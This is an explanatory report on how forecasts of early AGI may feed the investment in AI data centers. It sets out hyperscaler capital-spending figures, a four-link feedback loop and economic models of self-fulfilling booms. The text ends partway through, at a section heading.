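# How Forecasts of Early AGI Drive AI Investment and the Data-Center Buildout

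## What is being built, who pays for it, and how could a forecast be part of the cause?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Some developers, investors and analysts expect it within a few years, and people in the field call that expectation "short timelines". Meanwhile five American technology companies are on course to spend nearly five times as much on data centers and other long-lived assets in 2026 as they did in 2022.

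Forecasts of early AGI and spending on data centers may reinforce each other. A person who expects AGI by 2030 has a reason to pay for computers now. Those computers help researchers build better AI, which makes the original expectation look sound. This feedback loop is hard to establish, because spending and progress would also rise together if customers just wanted more of the AI that already exists.

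In this report, compute is the computing power that developers use to train, study and run AI models. Capital spending, or capex, is a firm's spending on long-lived assets such as chips, buildings and power equipment. A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. A hyperscaler is a company that runs very large cloud data centers: Amazon, Alphabet (the parent of Google), Microsoft, Meta or Oracle. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, by the Bank of Italy economists Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), uses "hyperscaler" only for Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and treats Meta as a borderline case because its data centers mostly serve its own apps.

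### How a data center turns money into AI

Firms such as Nvidia design the chips, factories mostly in Asia make them, and server companies assemble them into racks. A hyperscaler buys the racks and installs them in a building with heavy-duty power, cooling and networking. At Alphabet, about 65% of investment in technical infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 went on servers and networking equipment, which the company expects to replace after about six years. The other 35% went on data centers, with useful lives of seven to 40 years. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a running tally of the big firms' spending, quotes both figures from Alphabet's management.

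The owner then uses the compute or rents it out, either by the hour for each chip or through large negotiated contracts. According to Carpinelli and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of what they need, while Google and Meta run their models in their own data centers. To train a model, a lab uses chips to process vast amounts of data and adjust the model's internal numbers until it performs well. This costs a great deal before the lab has sold anything. The lab also needs chips for experiments, and more chips to run the finished model for users, which engineers call inference. It charges businesses by the amount of text the model handles and sells subscriptions to individuals and offices. Investors have to cover any rent that those sales do not.

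Oracle, for example, handed over 131,000 AI chips at its campus in Abilene, Texas, in the three months to August 2026, and OpenAI trained its GPT-6 Astra model there, according to *甲骨文电话会*, 龙's account of Oracle's September earnings call.

The hyperscalers initially pay for the buildings and chips. Until recently they could do so comfortably out of their profits, but outside investors and lenders now carry part of the cost. Fitzgerald puts the combined free cash flow of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta (the cash left after running costs and capital spending) at $62 billion for the year to September 2026, down 70% from the year before. *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Alphabet's capital spending in the third quarter was 121% of its operating cash flow, and that the company sold $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion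 of notes.

### How much the firms are spending

The most careful public count is in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026). Its figures up to 2025 come from company filings, and its 2026 forecasts come mainly from management guidance. Wachter and Wachter also use the totals to infer how much growth the firms must be expecting. The amounts are in billions of dollars.

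| Year | Amazon | Alphabet | Microsoft | Meta | Oracle | Total | Share of US GDP | Share of US private fixed investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 64 | 31 | 24 | 31 | 5 | 155 | 0.6% | 3.3% |
| 2023 | 53 | 32 | 28 | 28 | 9 | 150 | – | – |
| 2024 | 83 | 53 | 44 | 39 | 7 | 226 | 0.8% | 4.3% |
| 2025 | 132 | 91 | 65 | 72 | 21 | 381 | 1.2% | 7.1% |
| 2026 (forecast) | 200 | 180 | 175 | 135 | 65 | 755 | 2.4% | 13.7% |
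| 2027 (estimate) | 285 | 255 | 250 | 195 | 105 | 1,090 | 3.4% | 19.2% |

Spending was flat until 2023 and then rose sharply. For comparison, investment in the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s peaked at about 1.5% of GDP. The GDP shares give only a sense of size, since the firms spend worldwide but the shares are calculated against American GDP. Carpinelli and colleagues stress that much of the hardware is also imported, so the buildout adds less to American output than the spending totals suggest. Some of the spending is not on AI. The 2022 total, in particular, includes Amazon's warehouses and a good deal of ordinary cloud computing.

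The growth from 2025 to 2026 also looks steeper than it was. Microsoft's "2025" is its fiscal year, which ended in June 2025, while its "2026" is the calendar year, so the two periods are eighteen months apart rather than twelve. The same is true of Oracle. No firm had issued formal guidance for 2027, so Wachter and Wachter based each estimate on signed leases, customer contracts, revenue targets and recent trends. The 2027 row is itself a forecast that assumes current plans go ahead.

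Spending guidance has risen since June. In October 2026 Amazon expected to spend about $220 billion for the year, Alphabet $195–205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta $135–145 billion. Fitzgerald puts the total at $720–740 billion, up from $690 billion for the same four in the June table. *Oracle Q1 Results* (Holloway, 2026) reports that Oracle expects to spend $90–95 billion in its fiscal year to May 2027. Adding that gives $810–835 billion for the five, though the periods do not match. The companies have given no figures for 2027, but Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects its spending to "increase significantly". Fitzgerald thinks the four will likely spend a trillion dollars that year.

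Other totals in circulation are higher or lower for three main reasons.

Spending totals differ partly because they count different firms. The market researcher TrendForce counts nine, including the Chinese companies ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu, and puts their capital spending at $957 billion for 2026 and more than $1.5 trillion for 2027, as reported in EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026). The five-firm table leaves out Elon Musk's xAI, which Wachter and Wachter put at $40 billion in 2026, and the "neoclouds", smaller companies such as CoreWeave that specialize in renting out AI chips.

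The calendar is another, as Microsoft and Oracle show.

The last is the treatment of leases and of equipment that customers pay for. Under a finance lease, a company rents an asset on terms so long that accountants treat it much like a purchase. Microsoft and Meta include some of these payments in their capital spending, while Amazon, Alphabet and Oracle report cash purchases. Oracle's figure also omits chips that its customers supply themselves. *Big Tech Earnings Put AI Returns in Focus Ahead of Fed Decision* (EconoTimes, 2026) cites a July estimate by the data firm FactSet of about $800 billion for 2026, including finance leases and customer prepayments. *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) gives analysts' forecasts, compiled by S&P's Visible Alpha service, of $790 billion for 2026 and $1.2 trillion for 2027.

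### The four links of the loop

In the feedback loop, forecasts of early AGI attract investment, the investment pays for computing power, the computing power makes AI systems more capable, and their progress prompts new forecasts. Each step is a causal claim that could be false even if the others are true.

A forecast raises capital only if someone who controls money believes it and therefore spends more, or sooner, than they otherwise would. What companies say is weak evidence of this. In Meta's results release (Meta, 2026), founder Mark Zuckerberg presented the quarter as progress toward "personal superintelligence for everyone". Fitzgerald counted no mention of superintelligence from Amazon or Alphabet that quarter, yet both spent more than Meta. Every data center also rests on some forecast, because the builder pays long before the customers do. Amazon's management, for example, believes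 its cloud business can grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, which is a sales forecast that someone could hold without any view on AGI.

Investment increases compute only if it buys additional working chips, and some of the money may go to higher prices instead. TrendForce expects revenue from AI servers to rise by more than 90% in 2027 but shipments by only about 36%, which implies about 40% more revenue per server. Part of that increase reflects more powerful machines, and part reflects shortages, especially of memory. Late deliveries can also delay spending. Microsoft lowered its 2026 guidance by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. Some of the compute also has to reach researchers, because chips used only to answer a bank's customers earn revenue but do not train the next model.

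Extra chips add to AI capability only if they yield better AI than the same researchers would have produced without them. Researchers also find methods that reach a given result with less compute. If most progress comes from ideas that take little compute to find, this link in the loop is weak, because the new data centers mainly serve users. The link is much stronger if finding the ideas requires large experiments that use a lot of compute.

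More capable AI systems strengthen the next forecast only if people see them and conclude that AGI is nearer, or more certain, than they had thought. Progress that merely matches expectations may sustain investment, but it gives nobody a reason to invest more. A second feedback loop runs through sales. Better models attract paying customers, whose payments fund the next data center without anyone having to believe in AGI.

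The links form a chain, so their strengths multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that each link passes on half of any proportional change, so a 10% rise in whatever measures the forecast brings 5% more capital, which brings 2.5% more compute, and so on. One trip round the loop then returns a sixteenth of the original push, and all the trips together add less than 7% to it. If each link passed on nine tenths, one trip would return about two thirds, and the push would end up nearly three times its original size. A loop can therefore exist but have little effect, and showing that it matters requires showing that all four links are fairly strong.

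### Three cases that look alike

Confident forecasts, then heavy spending, then better AI: at least three different histories would leave that record.

In one scenario, the forecast causes the progress. If investors and developers had expected AGI in 2060, they would have built less, and AI would have improved more slowly.

In another, the forecasters correctly saw where research was heading, and the progress would have come at about the same time even if nobody had believed them. This can be true even if the forecast led people to invest a great deal of money, as long as that money didn't produce the advances.

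In the remaining history, rising demand causes both the buildout and the growing confidence in AGI. Customers pay for more AI, firms build data centers to serve them, and analysts who watch the sales and the products grow more confident about AGI. Firms would build the same data centers without the AGI forecast.

Asking what would have happened without the forecast is more useful than looking at the order of events, since the forecast may come first in all three. Here the evidence for demand deserves weight. *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (王, 2026), a round-up of the October results, gives year-on-year revenue growth of 39% at Amazon's cloud business, 48% at Microsoft's and 103% at Google's, the last of these helped by sales of Google's own AI chips. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, told analysts, "We still have demand that exceeds supply" (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial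 report card*). Oracle reported that 97.9% of its AI chips were in use. When rental contracts came up for renewal, the chips fetched 20% more than before, although most were at least four years old.

These signs suggest that the data centers are being used. But the forecast may still be behind some of the demand, because some of the largest customers are frontier labs. Wachter and Wachter's estimate of Amazon's 2027 spending is based partly on commitments by OpenAI and Anthropic to use several gigawatts' worth of Amazon's chips. Whatever a lab pays for from its own sales is ordinary demand, but whatever it pays for with money from investors betting on AGI depends on the forecast, even though the cloud company records it as revenue. All three histories may be partly true, each for a different share of the money.

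It helps to classify individual investments rather than the boom as a whole, by asking whether each project would still be profitable if AI capabilities stopped at today's level. An investment is demand-driven if current paid usage and its ordinary growth would make it profitable, and forecast-driven if its profit depends on AI reaching capabilities it does not yet have.

The test holds AI capabilities fixed but allows the number of users and the cost of running the systems to change. Meta concedes that its Muse AI is expensive to run, and expects to make it more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. A bet on running the same system more cheaply could count as demand-driven, provided that enough people will pay for what Muse already does. A forecast-driven investment also need not be a bet on AGI. A data center that is profitable only if AI agents learn to run a month-long engineering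 project alone is forecast-driven, even if its owner thinks AGI is decades away. Nor is a forecast-driven investment necessarily reckless, since the forecast may be right.

The forecast can also justify only part of a building. If present customers would fill 60,000 of its 100,000 chips, the forecast accounts for the other 40,000. A single firm whose research program disappoints could reasonably expect to rent its chips to ordinary customers instead. But if AI capabilities stopped improving, every firm with spare chips would try this at once and rents would fall. Some projects that look safe at today's rents would then fail the test, because today's rents already include what the labs and their backers will pay for the chance of better AI.

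## Can expectations alone sustain an investment boom?

A company that builds a data center may earn more if other companies are building too, because suppliers of chips and power expand, software firms write programs for the new machines, and frontier labs rent space with money from their own investors. If returns depend strongly enough on what others do, the same technology and the same customers could support two outcomes. Either everyone invests and makes money, or everyone stays out because investing alone would lose money. Economists call this multiple equilibria. In an equilibrium, nobody could do better by changing course alone, and when there is more than one, people's beliefs about each other can decide which comes about.

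### A worked example

Suppose many investors each decide whether to put one unit of money into AI. A unit invested returns a + 0.6x, where x is the share of investors who invest. The term a covers everything that does not depend on the other investors, such as what the models can do and what customers will pay for them. Investing is profitable if the return is above 1.

When a = 0.8, an investor who expects all the others to stay out would get back only 0.8, so she stays out too. If she expects them all to invest, she would get back 1.4, so she invests. Whichever of these expectations everyone shares turns out to be correct. The tipping point is x = 1/3, where 0.8 + 0.6x equals 1. If investors expect slightly more than a third of their peers to invest, investing is profitable, so more of them do it and the share climbs to 100%. If they expect slightly less than a third, the share falls to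 zero.

Beliefs lose this power when a is high enough or low enough.

| a | Return if nobody else invests | Return if everybody invests | Tipping point | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | none | Nobody invests |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.1 | x = 5/6 | Depends on beliefs |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.4 | x = 1/3 | Depends on beliefs |
| 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.7 | none | Everybody invests |

Investing is profitable above a = 1 even for someone who expects to be the only investor, and it loses money below a = 0.4 even if everyone invests. A forecast of a boom can therefore bring one about only when a is between 0.4 and 1. The lower a is within that range, the more of their peers investors must expect to invest. At a = 0.5 they must expect more than five-sixths to do so, while at a = 0.8 a little over a third is enough.

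Some forecasts are about investment itself, such as "everyone is about to pour money into AI". Others are about what AI will be able to do, such as a forecast that AI agents will soon run engineering projects. If a forecast of the second kind is well founded, it can justify investing regardless of what other people believe. Forecasts of early AGI usually make both kinds of claim, so it is hard for outsiders to tell which one led people to invest.

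### Amplification without a second equilibrium

The term 0.6x in the example represents what economists call strategic complementarity. Cooper and John (1988), in *Coordinating Coordination Failures in Keynesian Models*, use the phrase for any situation in which it becomes worthwhile for players to do more when another player does more. They distinguish it from a spillover, where one player's action changes the others' profits but may not change their best choice.

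Cooper and John prove that complementarity is necessary for multiple equilibria but not sufficient, because the strength of each player's response also matters. Suppose every firm raises its AI budget by 50 cents when the average budget of the others rises by a dollar. News that would have led each firm, on its own, to spend $1 more now leads it to spend $2 more, because the firms respond to each other's increases. If they respond by 90 cents, the final increase is $10. In both cases there is only one equilibrium, and spending returns to where it started if the news proves false. A second equilibrium can exist only if, at some level of spending, each firm responds to a one-dollar increase by the others with at least a dollar of its own. Even a feedback loop that passes on nine tenths of each change at all four links falls short of this, so it cannot sustain a boom after the initial push ends.

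The 0.6 could also be negative, meaning that each firm's investment lowers the return on the others'. Builders of data centers compete for the same chips, memory and grid connections, which raises everyone's costs, and later for the same customers, which lowers the rents they can charge. Cooper and John call this strategic substitutability. If the return were 1.4 − 0.6x, investors would keep coming in until two-thirds of them had invested, and that would be the only equilibrium, whatever they believed about each other. For AI, the sign probably depends on the time horizon. This year, one firm's order for memory chips delays another's, but over five years the same orders may pay for new memory factories and make the chips cheaper for both. A firm that fears falling behind may also match a rival's spending even if the extra spending leaves both of them poorer.

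Cooper and John review a model by the economist John Bryant that resembles the AI supply chain quite closely. Output in Bryant's model depends on the smallest contribution any supplier makes, so no supplier gains by contributing more than the lowest contributor among the others. Any contribution from zero up to the efficient level is therefore an equilibrium if every supplier chooses it. Similarly, a data center needs chips, memory and electricity, and cannot run if any of them is missing. A memory maker that doubts power companies will expand therefore has a reason not to expand.

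When each player's investment benefits the others, all the players prefer the equilibrium with the most investment. Cooper and John call it a coordination failure when the players end up in a worse one. This ranking counts only the players' interests, so it leaves out people who lose work to AI or bear its risks without owning any of it.

Economists first developed this way of thinking for poor countries. In 1943 Paul Rosenstein-Rodan argued that firms might fail to industrialize because each was waiting for the others, and that a "big push" in many industries at once could succeed where single projects would fail. Kevin Murphy, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny modeled the argument mathematically in the late 1980s. Krugman (1989) explains in *History vs. Expectations* that their result comes from combining economies of scale with the size of the market. A modern factory is profitable only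 if it can sell a great deal, which depends on whether other firms have industrialized.

The comparison with AI holds only in part. Labs, cloud companies and chip makers buy from one another, so each one's expansion enlarges the others' market. But banks, hospitals and software firms could also buy AI, and their incomes do not depend on the buildout. An AI company in a rich country can sell to people who were already rich, which the firms in Rosenstein-Rodan's story could not do.

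### Beliefs with nothing behind them

If there are two equilibria, something has to lead people to expect the same one. Cass and Shell (1983) asked in *Do Sunspots Matter?* whether a random event could do this even if it doesn't change what people want, own or can produce. They called such an event a sunspot.

The economy in their paper has two goods, no production and two generations. Before anyone knows whether there will be sunspots, the older generation can trade securities that pay out only if sunspots appear or only if they don't. The younger generation is born too late to take part. If everyone could trade beforehand and agreed on the odds, sunspots would have no effect, because people who dislike risk would not let their consumption depend on an irrelevant event. If people disagreed about the odds, they would bet against each other and sunspots would matter. When the younger generation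 cannot trade beforehand, there is always an equilibrium in which sunspots have no effect, but there can be others in which prices and consumption depend on them, even though everybody is rational and has the probabilities right.

Data-center builders face a similar problem because they cannot yet trade with some of their future customers. A company that will want thousands of AI agents in 2031 may not exist yet, so it cannot sign a contract today that would help builders decide whether to go ahead. Long rental contracts partly solve this problem, but the labs that sign many of them are also guessing about future demand.

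The AGI forecast itself fits the model less well because it rests on evidence about what AI systems can do. That makes it information about a, whereas a sunspot is by definition uninformative. The sunspot model therefore applies only to the part of a change in mood that goes beyond the evidence, as when a widely read essay makes investors bolder without telling them anything new. And since people in Cass and Shell's model economy produce nothing, the paper shows only that beliefs based on sunspots can move prices and consumption. A further argument is needed to show that such beliefs can get anything built.

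### When beliefs can outweigh the starting point

Krugman makes part of that argument and gives a condition under which it holds. In his model, workers in an ordinary sector always earn 1, while each worker in a new sector produces more as more people work there. The new sector's wage would be below 1 if nobody worked there and above 1 if everybody did, so the economy can settle with everyone in either sector.

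Krugman writes that most economists at the time assumed history would determine which outcome an economy reached. In their account, workers gradually move to whichever sector pays more today, so a new sector grows if it starts out large enough and shrinks otherwise. But workers will move gradually only if moving is costly, Krugman argues, and a costly move is an investment. A sensible worker will therefore consider future wages as well as today's. Because future wages depend on where other workers go, beliefs about where they will go can be self-fulfilling.

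In the model, beliefs can decide the outcome only if

r² < 4βγ,

where r is the interest rate, β measures how strongly the new sector's wage rises with its size, and γ measures how fast workers can move. When this condition holds, there is a range of starting points, which Krugman calls the overlap, from which the economy can reach either extreme depending on what people expect. Outside the overlap, history decides.

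A high interest rate favors history, because people who discount the future heavily care little about what others will do later. A small β also favors history, because other people's choices then hardly affect anyone's wage. Slow adjustment has the same effect. If workers can move only slowly, wages will stay close to today's for years whatever anyone believes, so people may as well follow today's wages. In Krugman's numerical example, with r at 0.1 and β at 1, the overlap disappears once γ falls to 0.0025. By the same formula, doubling r to 0.2 would raise that threshold fourfold, to 0.01.

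For AI, the conditions are mixed. Companies can change their spending plans quickly, as the hyperscalers' recent budgets show, but power connections and memory factories take years to build. Short-lived equipment also makes it harder for expectations alone to sustain a boom. Servers last about six years, so a builder whose profit depends on other people's investment needs that investment to arrive soon, much as it would if interest rates were higher. A boom driven purely by belief is therefore less likely in chips than in assets that last for decades, such as land and power lines.

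Inside the overlap, the model allows almost any path. The economy can go straight to either extreme, swing back and forth on the way, or stay still until a random moment when everybody starts to move. Krugman finds most such stories "fairly silly" but sees nothing in the model to rule them out. This is a serious weakness in explaining an actual boom, because the model is equally compatible with a slump or with a boom that starts after a random delay.

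### How slight doubts select one outcome

Models with multiple equilibria usually assume that everyone knows the fundamentals exactly, knows that everyone else knows them, and is certain how the others will behave. In *Global Games*, Morris and Shin (2000) trace the multiple equilibria to this unrealistic assumption. Building on work by Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme, they give each investor a slightly inaccurate private estimate of the fundamentals. This small change can leave only one equilibrium.

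In the worked example, each investor has her own estimate of a, knows that it contains a small error, and has no other information. An investor whose estimate is exactly 0.4 expects about half of the others to have lower estimates, and people with estimates below 0.4 never invest. She therefore expects x to be at most about one half and her return to be at most 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7, so she stays out. So does anyone whose estimate is only slightly higher. Investors with estimates a little above those can then expect these people to stay out as well, so they also stay out.

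The same reasoning also works downward from the highest estimates. An investor with an estimate of 1.0 knows that about half of the others have higher estimates and will invest regardless. She therefore expects a return of at least 1.3 and invests, which makes investing safer for people with slightly lower estimates.

Both lines of reasoning lead to a cutoff estimate of 0.7. An investor with that estimate can't tell whether it is high or low compared with everyone else's, so she treats every value of x between 0 and 1 as equally likely. She therefore expects half of the others to invest, which makes her expected return 0.7 + 0.3 = 1 and leaves her indifferent. Investors with higher estimates invest, and those with lower estimates stay out.

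Real investors do not need to work through all these steps. Morris and Shin point out that investors can reach the same choice by estimating a, treating every value of x as equally likely, and taking the option that pays better on that basis.

In this version, beliefs about other people still matter, but they depend on the technology. When a is between 0.4 and 0.7, nobody invests, even though everyone would profit if everyone did. Everyone invests when a is between 0.7 and 1, although anyone investing alone would lose money. Because the switch happens at a single point, an improvement in AI that raises a from 0.68 to 0.72 could turn almost no investment into almost universal investment. A sudden boom after a modest technical advance therefore doesn't prove that investors could have formed different beliefs about one another given the same technology.

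The result depends on investors having little public information to coordinate on. Suppose private estimates have a typical error (standard deviation) of 0.06, and everyone also sees a public estimate that a is 0.7. By Morris and Shin's formula, there are again two stable outcomes if the public estimate's typical error is below about 0.10. The public estimate can therefore make beliefs self-fulfilling again even if it is less accurate than the private ones, because each investor knows that all the others have seen it too.

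Public news can also move investors by more than its content warrants even when there is only one equilibrium. Suppose the public estimate is a gloomy 0.6, with a typical error of 0.15. Investors will then invest only if their own best estimate, which already takes the public figure into account, is above roughly 0.78 instead of 0.70, because each expects the others to be gloomier than she is. Morris and Shin cite a study by Michael Chwe of advertising during the Super Bowl, when advertisers pay unusually high prices per viewer. Chwe found that the advertisers who pay this premium tend to sell things people want partly because others have them, such as the Apple Macintosh. Sellers of such products have a reason to pay extra for viewers who know that everyone else is watching, which makers of batteries lack.

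AI has many public signals. Hyperscalers publish their spending plans every quarter, developers publish benchmark scores, and share prices are public. Spending guidance is an especially strong signal, because a cloud company that raises it reveals something about its customers' orders and also announces a good part of x. So the conditions under which Morris and Shin's argument rules out self-fulfilling beliefs may well not hold here.

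AI investment also differs from the example because it has a few very large investors whose actions are public. Wachter and Wachter forecast that Amazon and Alphabet will account for about half of the five hyperscalers' capital spending in 2026. In the example with a = 0.8, two investors of that size could pass the tipping point of one third by themselves, and others could follow without having to guess whether enough investors would join. Morris and Shin describe something similar in cities, where one well-publicized investment in a run-down neighborhood can draw in other firms that were waiting for others to invest.

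### A model made for AI

*Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (Caballero, 2026) is the most direct attempt to apply these ideas to AI. Its premise is that a data center running trained models is capital that does the work of labor. Ordinarily, each extra machine adds less than the one before because there are only so many workers to use it. If AI capital also supplies the labor, the return on capital stays level over a long stretch instead of falling. Meanwhile, income shifts from workers to the owners of capital, who save a larger share of it as they get richer, and their saving pushes interest rates down.

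An economy settles where the return on a unit of capital just covers wear and tear plus interest. With ordinary capital, there is typically one such point. In Caballero's model, the required return falls as the capital stock grows, while the actual return holds steady for a while, so the two can be equal at more than one level of capital. The economy can therefore settle with either a little AI capital or a lot.

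Caballero has changed his account of how an economy might move from a low-capital to a high-capital equilibrium. In the abstract he published in January, high valuations could carry the economy to the high-capital equilibrium, and a loss of confidence could set off a self-fulfilling crash. In his July revision, an economy that starts with little capital has only one path consistent with rational pricing, and on that path it stays where it is. To escape, investors must temporarily overestimate what AI capital will earn. They bid up its price, firms build, and disappointing returns then gradually correct the belief. If firms have installed enough capital by then, prices fall but the capital stays, because the economy can now sustain it. If the correction comes too soon, the economy slides back to the low-capital state.

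In the revised model, expectations sustain the boom but are not self-fulfilling, because the extra returns investors expect never arrive. The capital remains, and workers end up with higher wages but a smaller share of total income, while the capitalists who financed the boom bear the fall in prices. Caballero also allows a more charitable reading, in which the optimists made a fair bet on an uncertain technology and lost.

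How well the model describes the present buildout depends partly on how long the equipment lasts. Capital must earn enough to cover its depreciation, so the high-capital state is harder to sustain with servers that last six years than with long-lived assets such as railways. The model also assumes that AI can take over a wide range of workers' tasks. If it can take over only a few, returns stay level for only a short range as capital grows, and the high-capital state may not exist. In principle, the model can be tested against real interest rates, which should rise during the boom as firms compete for savings, and fall below their earlier level only if the boom succeeds.

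### Booms that need only one equilibrium

In several older theories, investment can boom before productivity rises, without a second equilibrium. The simplest is that people have learned something about the future. Beaudry and Portier (2006), in *Stock Prices, News and Economic Fluctuations*, looked in American data for stock-price movements that came with no immediate change in productivity but preceded one some years later. They interpret these movements as reflecting news about future technology. Such news brought a boom in consumption, investment and hours worked a few years before productivity rose, and they estimate that it explains about half of business-cycle fluctuations.

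That estimate depends on treating stock prices as news about the future. Expectations alone also don't produce a boom in standard models, because people who learn that they will be richer want to consume more and work less now, which leaves less to invest. Modelers have to add further assumptions to get a boom.

AI fits the news account in that investors are spending money before most of the productivity it is supposed to bring has arrived. In the worked example, investors learn that *a* will be above 1 by the time their data centers open, so they build regardless of what they think of each other. Wachter and Wachter can explain the hyperscalers' spending with a model in which investors expect occasional jumps in AI productivity. A collapse that followed no bad news about AI or its customers would be hard to explain with the news account, but one would expect it if investors had merely lost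 confidence in one another.

Investors may also be uncertain about a technology and learn about it as they go. Suppose a data center costs 1. It will earn 5 if AI agents come to do engineering work unaided, which has a 20% chance of happening, and 0.5 otherwise. The expected payoff is 1.4, so building it is sensible. Four times out of five, though, the owner will end up with an asset worth half its cost. Onlookers will then say there was a bubble, even though the decision to build was reasonable and didn't depend on anyone else investing.

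Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi built a fuller model of this kind in 2009, in which share prices can rise and then fall even if the technology succeeds. While the technology is small and experimental, investors can spread its risk by holding other assets. Once the whole economy adopts it, they can no longer avoid that risk, so they demand a higher return and pay less for the shares. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) draws on this model in its survey of whether AI is in a bubble.

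The learning account suits AI because uncertainty is wide and each new model brings more evidence. But it leaves out any effect of the investment on what AI becomes able to do. In the simple example above, investors discover whether AI agents can do engineering, but they do not fund the research that gives agents that ability.

Speculators who plan to resell, by contrast, do depend on other people's beliefs. Wang and Chen split an asset's price into the value of its future earnings and a bubble, which is the extra amount buyers pay because they hope to sell to someone else. Rational investors will hold the bubble only if they expect it to grow at the rate of return they require. If earnings justify a price of 100, the asset sells for 120 and investors require 10% a year, the extra 20 must grow to about 39 after seven years. If there is also a 20% chance each year that the bubble bursts, it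 must grow by 37.5% in each year it survives.

A bubble of this sort cannot easily form in the price of a server. Everyone knows that a server will be nearly worthless in a decade, so nobody will overpay for it near the end of its life, and buyers who foresee this have no reason to overpay earlier. Company shares have no fixed lifespan. If they become overpriced, the company can sell stock to raise money cheaply and spend it on servers. Alphabet's recent stock sale shows that companies can raise money this way, though not that its stock was overpriced. Wang and Chen find the clearest signs of bubble-like pricing among highly valued private developers of AI models, AI application companies with thin profits, and speculative data-center projects. They think revenue and high margins support much of the value of the largest listed infrastructure firms.

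### Profits that come true and technology that comes true

People who call an AGI forecast self-fulfilling may mean that investors profit because other investors believed the forecast, or that AGI arrives because the forecast attracted the money to build it.

Investors can profit without the technology advancing. In the worked example with a = 0.8, everyone who invests gets 1.4 if everyone else does too, even if AI doesn't improve. How long such profits can last depends on where the extra 0.6 comes from. If a larger industry makes parts cheaper and software more useful, customers benefit and the returns can continue. If the extra comes from the next round of investors, the returns end when those investors stop putting money in. Caballero's model doesn't require better technology either, since the boom leaves behind more AI capital but each unit of it works no better than before.

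AGI can also arrive while investors lose money. Suppose returns follow 1.4 − 0.6x, so that each new data center takes business from the others. If an exciting forecast leads everybody to build anyway, they get back 1.4 − 0.6 = 0.8 for each unit invested. Researchers may still have used the data centers to reach AGI, and the owners may have lost money because access to it was cheap.

The example can represent spending that advances the technology if this year's investment raises next year's a. Suppose a starts at 0.8 and rises to 1.1 if everyone invests. The first round of investors has to believe that others will invest, but the second does not, because investing now pays even for someone who invests alone. A burst of optimism would then have a permanent effect, and a more complete one than in Caballero's model, where some capital must already be in place before it becomes worth sustaining.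 If the same spending raised a only to 0.85, the second round would again depend on confidence, and an investor who doubted that others would invest would be right to leave.

Confidence cannot determine which of these happens. Whether a thousand more experiments produce a better model depends on whether the research approach works, even if the whole market believes in it.

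## How does a forecast of early AGI enter a decision to build?

Anyone who wants AI chips running in 2028 has to commit to them before knowing what the models of 2028 can do or who will pay for them. At a conference in December 2025, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei said that data centers take one to two years to build, so his company already had to decide how much compute it would need in 2027. He couldn't yet say whether its 2026 revenue would be $20 billion or $50 billion, according to Sources' *Anthropic's AI bubble 'YOLO' warning*.

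Ordering late is risky because parts are scarce. *Alphabet's Capital Spending Outruns Cash Flow as Intel Faces Supply Limits* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Intel said shortages of packaging, memory and other components were holding back its shipments. The commitments are also long, with Alphabet's running past 2031, according to Rijo (2026) in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*.

Every builder has to forecast how much compute customers and researchers will want. A forecast of early AGI enters the decision when the builder asks how much more they would want if AI could do things it cannot do today.

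### From a date for AGI to an order for compute

Amodei gave his fullest account of this in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He had a hunch, at about 50/50, that AI would amount to a "country of geniuses in a data center" within one to three years. He means systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners intellectually and can do the computer work that people do, which is a higher bar than AGI. Patel asked why Anthropic was not buying all the compute it could get.

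Amodei replied that even if he knew when the technology would arrive, he would not know when the revenue would follow. He thought trillions of dollars in sales might come a year or two after the breakthrough, or possibly as many as five, though he doubted it would take that long. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $10 billion a year and had been growing tenfold annually. Two more years of that growth would bring it to $1 trillion by the end of 2027. To serve that demand, the company would have to commit in advance to buying $1 trillion of compute a year for perhaps five years. If revenue then reached only $800 billion, he said, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy. If revenue grew fivefold a year instead, it would reach only $250 billion, a quarter of the annual compute bill. If the tenfold growth came a year late, revenue would cover a tenth of the bill.

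He therefore thought a lab in this position could support hundreds of billions of dollars of compute, not trillions. Anthropic had bought enough compute for strong growth but not for another tenfold rise, and he relied on its profit margins to absorb mistakes. In his illustrative figures, a lab pays $100 billion a year for compute and uses half of it to serve customers who pay $150 billion. If compute is its only cost, sales can fall a third below that figure before the lab loses money. Researchers can use any compute that customers don't, but that brings in no revenue to help pay for it.

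Patel was not persuaded. He argued that real geniuses could found their own companies or do AI research, so they would be worth the money even if banks and drug companies were slow to hire them. He thought Amodei's caution suited someone who believed trillions in revenue were ten years away. Amodei rejected that and said he expected them before 2030. His caution is easier to reconcile with that forecast than Patel allowed, because a company that goes bankrupt in 2028 gains nothing from being right about 2029. How much computing capacity a lab orders therefore depends as much on its confidence about when customers will pay as on its belief in short timelines.

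In May 2026 Amodei said that Anthropic had prepared for tenfold growth a year, "and yet we saw 80x", according to VentureBeat. He was annualizing growth in the first quarter, which was roughly threefold, while the plan implied about 1.8-fold. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic ran short of compute and turned to Elon Musk for more. A shortage does less harm when a rival has capacity to rent out, but a lab can't count on that when it orders compute.

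### Why an order can follow the optimists

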